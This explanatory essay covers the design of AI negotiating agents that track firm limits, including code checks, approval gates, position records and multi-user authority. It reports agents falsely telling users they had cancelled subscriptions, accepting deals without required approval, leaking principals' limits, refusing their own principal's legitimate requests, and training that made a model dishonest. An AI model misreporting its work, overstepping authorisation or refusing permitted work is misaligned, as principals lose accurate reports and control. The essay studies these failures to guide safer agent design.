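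Behavioural evidence is indirect, so the next step would be a probe. Researchers would assign real limits to simulated sellers and have sellers with different limits use the same words. The probe would be trained to predict from the agent's activations whether a seller had reached its limit. It should work on unfamiliar items and phrasings, and do better than a simple predictor given only the wording or the raw prices.

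The researchers could copy activations from a conversation with a firm seller into one with a flexible seller. If the probe works but this swap barely changes the agent's offers, that would suggest the agent represents the seller's firmness without using it. If the swap changes the offers but the agent still accepts losing deals, the reward for closing deals becomes a more likely explanation, which the researchers could test by retraining the agent with a penalty for losing deals. If the probe detects only the wording, that would suggest the agent relies on surface phrases.

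A probe that finds nothing would be harder to interpret. In The Chameleon, the models named the secret word more accurately when asked than Sobotka and colleagues could read it from the activations, because the readout they used for that task was crude. A probe for firmness could likewise fail because the researchers looked in the wrong place, even if the model does represent firmness.

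## Designing agents that keep track of what is final

A developer who can't tell how a model represents firmness can still store firm positions outside the model, in program code that anyone can read and test.

### Keeping the limit outside the language model

He et al. built an agent like this in 2018. They call it a hybrid because a learned model and hand-written rules share the decisions. The learned model uses the last two dialogue acts to choose the type of the next move, such as a counteroffer. The rules then set the price, which for a counteroffer is the midpoint between the two sides' current prices. The agent rejects any offer worse than its bottom line and accepts all others.

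The table compares it with the study's other negotiators on CraigslistBargain. People rated human-likeness from 1 to 5 after each chat. In the last column, every failed negotiation counts as −1.

| Negotiator | Utility in completed deals | Deals | Human-likeness | Utility including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.07 | 91% | 4.3 | −0.15 |
| Imitation, words | −0.32 | 75% | 3.0 | −0.49 |
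| Imitation, dialogue acts | 0.06 | 84% | 3.3 | −0.11 |
| Hybrid | 0.23 | 75% | 3.6 | −0.08 |
| Reward training, dialogue acts | 1.00 | 22% | 2.8 | −0.56 |

The hybrid got better prices than people did and was rated the most human-like bot in the study. It lost more deals than people did, but still scored slightly better than them in the last column.

He et al. attribute the hybrid's success to the rule that a small compromise is better than sticking to one price, so the bottom line may not have contributed much. The hybrid also did well on Deal or No Deal, where the bottom line is always zero. It estimated what its partner valued and, when they disagreed, gave up the item that mattered least to it compared with how much it mattered to its partner. People rated its human-likeness 4.2 on this task, compared with 4.6 for other people.

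A developer who copies these rules should change two of them. Under the first, the agent accepts any offer within the limit, so with Ana's limit of $50 it would take $51 from Tom, who could pay $65. The agent needs a separate acceptance price that starts near the target and falls towards the limit as time runs out.

The other is the midpoint rule, which can take the agent past its own limit. If Ana's agent asks for $80 and Tom keeps offering $40, the agent's next prices are $60, $50 and $45, and the last is below its $50 limit. The published rules check the offers the agent receives but not the ones it makes, so a new version should also stop the agent's own offers at the limit.

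Developers today could use a language model for the talking and keep the limit in code. This would also help to keep the limit secret. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. The models revealed their principal's limit to the counterpart in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model, and all but one revealed the limit more often than they broke it. The model with the best overall results wrote to an internet company that its client would complain to the regulator unless the two sides agreed "at or above $145", and they settled at exactly $145.

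The counterpart in this test is a program that offers exactly the limit once it detects one. Adding one sentence that revealed a rule-based agent's limit cut the agent's share of the available gain from 70 per cent to zero. Liu notes that current language models are often much worse than this program at using such information, as the grocery negotiations showed.

A model that never receives the limit can't reveal it in a message, but it also can't plan around it. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The agent needs the $1,000 figure to decide when to counter and when to leave. As a compromise, the code can give the model a temporary range, such as "ask for at least $60", and widen it as the talks go on. The counterpart may still guess the limit from the pattern of offers.

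### Checking every acceptance

Code can also check each binding step before it takes effect, which is easy if the agent acts through typed commands. The check can allow the step, block it or refer it to the principal. In Liu's test, the principal sets one price that the agent may accept alone and a lower one that it must never go below. The agent has to ask before accepting a price between the two. If Ana's figures are $60 and $50, her agent can accept $62, must ask her about $54 and must refuse $48.

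In 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, the models accepted a price in the middle band or shared a protected document without asking for the required approval. Liu added a code check to one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which eliminated nearly all of its unauthorised deals. But the share of negotiations with the right outcome and no breach of duty did not rise significantly. The check doesn't read messages, so the model kept revealing information it should have kept private.

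The code should look up the principal's limit when the agent accepts a deal, because principals change their minds. In 30 per cent of Liu's situations, the principal tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the deals that agents reached after such a change, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one.

The code should also write the approval request. In 27 per cent of negotiations, gpt-oss-20b asked its principal to approve an amount that the counterpart had not offered, though no other model did so in more than 7 per cent. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, a separate program shows the user the exact action. The user's confirmation allows that action once, and any change needs a new confirmation. If Ana approves $54 with collection on Saturday and Tom then asks for delivery, the agent has to ask her again.

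A check like this will enforce a limit even if the limit is wrong, and it can't make a stubborn agent more flexible. If the model writes "Deal at $48!" and the code then blocks the acceptance, Tom will think that Ana has gone back on her word, so the system should hold the message until the check has passed.

### A record of positions

A negotiation produces many positions besides the limit, and the agent has to know which still stand. For each position, it can record who holds it, what it is, its status, and what may reopen it. The status can be tentative, firm, agreed (both sides have accepted it), or withdrawn (the holder has dropped or replaced it).

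For a counterpart's position, the agent can only write "claimed firm", because it doesn't know the real limit.

Suppose Ana's agent starts with two firm entries. She won't sell below $50, and the buyer has to collect the bookcase because she has no car. Only Ana can reopen these. The agent then has six turns with Tom:

| Turn | What happens | What changes in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom offers $45 and asks for delivery | Tom's $45 and delivery: tentative |
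| 2 | The agent asks for $65 and explains that the buyer has to collect | Agent's $65: tentative; a better offer may reopen it |
| 3 | Tom offers to collect on Saturday and calls $55 his final price | Tom's $45 and delivery: withdrawn. Saturday: tentative. Tom's $55: claimed firm; his next offer may reopen it |
| 4 | The agent accepts Saturday and comes down to $60 | Saturday: agreed; only both sides together can reopen it. Agent's $65: withdrawn. Agent's $60: tentative |
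| 5 | Tom makes a binding offer of $57 with collection on Sunday | Tom's $55: withdrawn, so it was not firm. Tom's $57 on Sunday: tentative. Saturday: still agreed, but Tom has asked to change it |
| 6 | The agent makes a binding offer of $57 with collection on Saturday | Agent's $60: withdrawn. Agent's $57 on Saturday: tentative until Tom accepts |

In turn 5, an agent that checked only the price would accept Tom's offer, since $57 is above the limit, but Ana might not be at home on Sunday. The record shows that the offer changes something they had already settled. The agent can ask Ana about Sunday, but it shouldn't decide for her.

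Now suppose Ana writes, before turn 5, that a neighbour has offered her $56. The agent marks the $50 limit as withdrawn and enters $56 as firm. If Tom then offers $55, an agent still using the $50 limit would accept a price she has ruled out.

Code can compare each binding step with the agreed entries. This check would have stopped an agent in the study by Yao and colleagues from buying all the wood after promising to leave its partner some.

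The record is hard to fill in correctly because, although a program can log binding offers exactly, a language model has to interpret the rest of the conversation. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar skill by having agents plan trips for groups of simulated travellers. Each traveller has preferences at four levels: must, prefer, avoid and reject. The benchmark keeps three tables for each traveller, one for their original preferences, one for the agent's estimate of them, and one for the preferences that remain after any compromise. When a traveller gives something up, the agent sees only an ordinary reply and has to update its own table from that.

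DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tables captured 64 per cent of the preferences, and none of the other eight models got above 31 per cent. The travellers rarely volunteered what they wanted, so some of the missing entries are probably due to poor questioning.

Recording who holds each position is also important. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that current memory systems erase features of group conversations that agents need for tasks such as tracking what each speaker believes.

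When code enforces the entries, a wrong one can do more harm than a missing one. If Tom says he "might manage Saturday" and the model records Saturday as agreed, the agent will hold him to a promise he never made. Each entry should therefore quote the words it is based on, so that the agent or its principal can check it.

### Training partners that leave

An agent needs practice against partners with real limits to learn when to press and when to accept, because a record of what is final doesn't teach this. Simulated partners that always give in teach it to ignore refusals. Its reward also needs to include the penalty that Bergemann and colleagues propose for breaking its own limit.

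Liu's scripted counterpart shows one way to build a partner that can leave a negotiation. From the fifth turn onward, the counterpart walks away if the agent twice in a row asks for much more than the counterpart could ever accept. A test agent that never conceded lost 97 per cent of its negotiations this way.

However, this counterpart would need changes before anyone trained an agent on it. Liu designed it for testing, and the claims of finality in its scripted tactics are false. Private buyers and sellers who bluff about a final offer give in after two firm refusals, and offers that are supposedly about to expire keep improving. An agent trained on this would probably learn to refuse every "final" offer twice, so some of its training partners should make final offers that really are final.

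Training an agent to be tough can also make it less honest. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.8, which did not have that training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A developer who trains an agent against harder partners should therefore measure its honesty as well as the deals it makes.

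### When the "no" comes from the principal

Suppose Tom says that $55 is his final price, which is $5 above Ana's minimum. Her agent can accept or press him for more, and Tom would have little reason to object to being pressed. Suppose also that pressing would raise the price to $60 if he is bluffing and lose the sale if he isn't. Pressing is then worthwhile if more than half of the buyers in his position are bluffing.

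When Ana tells her agent that $50 is final, she is using her authority to decide what it may do. Her decision stands even if she would have settled for $45 under pressure. An agent that keeps asking her about $45 to see whether she will give in is making a mistake, whatever she answers.

| | Tom says $55 is final | Ana says $50 is final |
|---|---|---|
| What the statement does | Makes a claim about his limit | Sets the limit for her agent |
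| Can it be a bluff? | Yes | No, though she may change her mind |
| What the agent may do | Test it, if the likely gain is worth the risk | Follow it, and tell her about relevant news |
| What changes the record | His next offer | A new instruction from her |

Ana's agent shouldn't hide things from her, though. If the shop withdraws its offer of $50, the agent should tell her, because she may want a new limit. It shouldn't raise the subject again unless it has something new to report.

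An agent that has learned from bargaining that people refuse less firmly when asked again could wrongly expect the same of the person it represents. If Ana refuses to let it accept $48, it might ask her again, or describe the offer more favourably the second time. This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested directly, though several experiments from 2026 test related mistakes.

The most relevant study shows that agents can confuse their principal with the counterpart. Li and Shi wrote a prompt that told agents to treat the counterpart as an untrustworthy stranger. In a 12-item test, the agents refused their own principal's legitimate requests nine times, such as a request for help with a self-review. A short tag on each message, identifying the reader as the principal or a third party, reduced the refusals to three. The tag still worked when the counterpart tried to fake it. The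 agents refused their principal's requests rather than pressing the principal to give in, but they had clearly applied a rule about counterparts to the principal.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), a second benchmark by the same Liu who tested the negotiating agents, examines whether outside pressure can soften a user's decision. In one part, a user asks an agent to cancel a subscription, and the company responds with a discount or a pause. When the user had included a sentence ruling out such offers in advance, none of the 17 models accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that sentence, they accepted 168 times, or 12.5 per cent. Four models accounted for all of these cases, and one of them accepted every time. The other 13 treated "cancel" as final without the extra instruction.

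Some agents also misreported the outcome. Across both versions, 440 attempts ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of them the agent told the user that it had cancelled. A principal can't correct a decision that an agent has reversed without saying so, so code should check the agent's report against what happened.

Agents also made the opposite mistake of treating an open question as settled. In some of the benchmark's booking tasks, the user's notes said that they were undecided about a feature and wanted the agent to ask, but agents asked in only 46 per cent of these tasks. In the standard tasks, where the user had a definite requirement, 14.4 per cent of bookings went to a cheaper option that didn't meet it. Repeating the requirement partway through reduced this to 4.2 per cent. Principals shouldn't have to repeat a requirement, and a record that marks it as firm could serve as the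 reminder instead.

Telling agents to ask more often isn't a complete solution. The models that did best in Liu's booking tasks generally asked fewer unnecessary questions, and a prompt that encouraged asking when unsure brought no significant improvement. All these results come from open-weight models, most of them small and run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the strongest current models may well do better.

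### When several people give instructions

Suppose Ana owns the bookcase with a flatmate, who tells the agent that $40 is fine. The agent now has two principals who disagree, and it must determine which of them can change the limit.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on instructions from several users with different levels of authority. In one example, a chief executive halts work on a new product while an engineer asks to continue. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9 out of 100 at choosing which instructions to follow. Models carried out instructions less accurately when they conflicted than when they were compatible. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86 to 62 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

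Standing refusals also weakened when requests were repeated. In another test, the models had to keep information such as salaries from unauthorised users who kept asking. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Here the agent gives way to someone else's persistence, which is the reverse of the mistake Ana's agent might make, but both mistakes undermine the principal's decision.

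Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, argue that code should enforce who may do what, because a model's compliance is never guaranteed. Their program works out each user's permissions before the model writes anything, then blocks any reply that contains restricted information. It preserved privacy against all the attacks they tried on four models, and raised instruction-following accuracy by up to 48.9 percentage points. The final check looks for a list of forbidden expressions, so an unexpected paraphrase could still reveal a negotiator's limit.

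The code also needs a rule for deciding who has authority. Yang and colleagues rank users by seniority for their test, but they don't recommend this for real use, where authority should come from ownership, delegation or consent. In the record for the bookcase, the entry for the limit could read "Ana and her flatmate together". The flatmate's $40 would then be tentative until Ana agreed.

### Delegated limits in Project Deal

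In Project Deal, an office marketplace that Anthropic ran, agents negotiated over people's own belongings. Each owner was interviewed for less than ten minutes about their limits and how they wanted their agent to negotiate, and their answers went into the agent's instructions. The owners couldn't step in after that, so all 186 deals depended on those answers.

Instructions about toughness had no clear effect. Once Anthropic allowed for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices, their advantage shrank to about $1 an item, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic doesn't think the agents were simply bad at following instructions. They could follow instructions about style very closely. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept up the persona through its listings and negotiations.

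Some agents revealed their limits in public. An employee called Mikaela let her agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it mentioned that limit in the same message in which it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The cowboy's advertisement seeking a bicycle said he had "up to $100" to spend, though the agent still bought one for $65 that the seller had priced at around $75. Everyone had the same $100 budget, so the advertisement revealed little, but an agent bargaining with a company should keep its limit private.

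One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. A request for approval would probably have prevented this, but the median item cost only $12, and approving every purchase would have defeated much of the purpose. Requiring approval only for expensive or unusual purchases might have been enough.

Anthropic's main text doesn't report how often agents sold something for less than the owner's minimum price. The owners' fairness ratings can't be used to estimate this, because people with the weaker model got worse deals but rated them as equally fair. Anthropic used the sellers' minimum prices in its analysis, so it could still count the sales below the minimum without rerunning the market.
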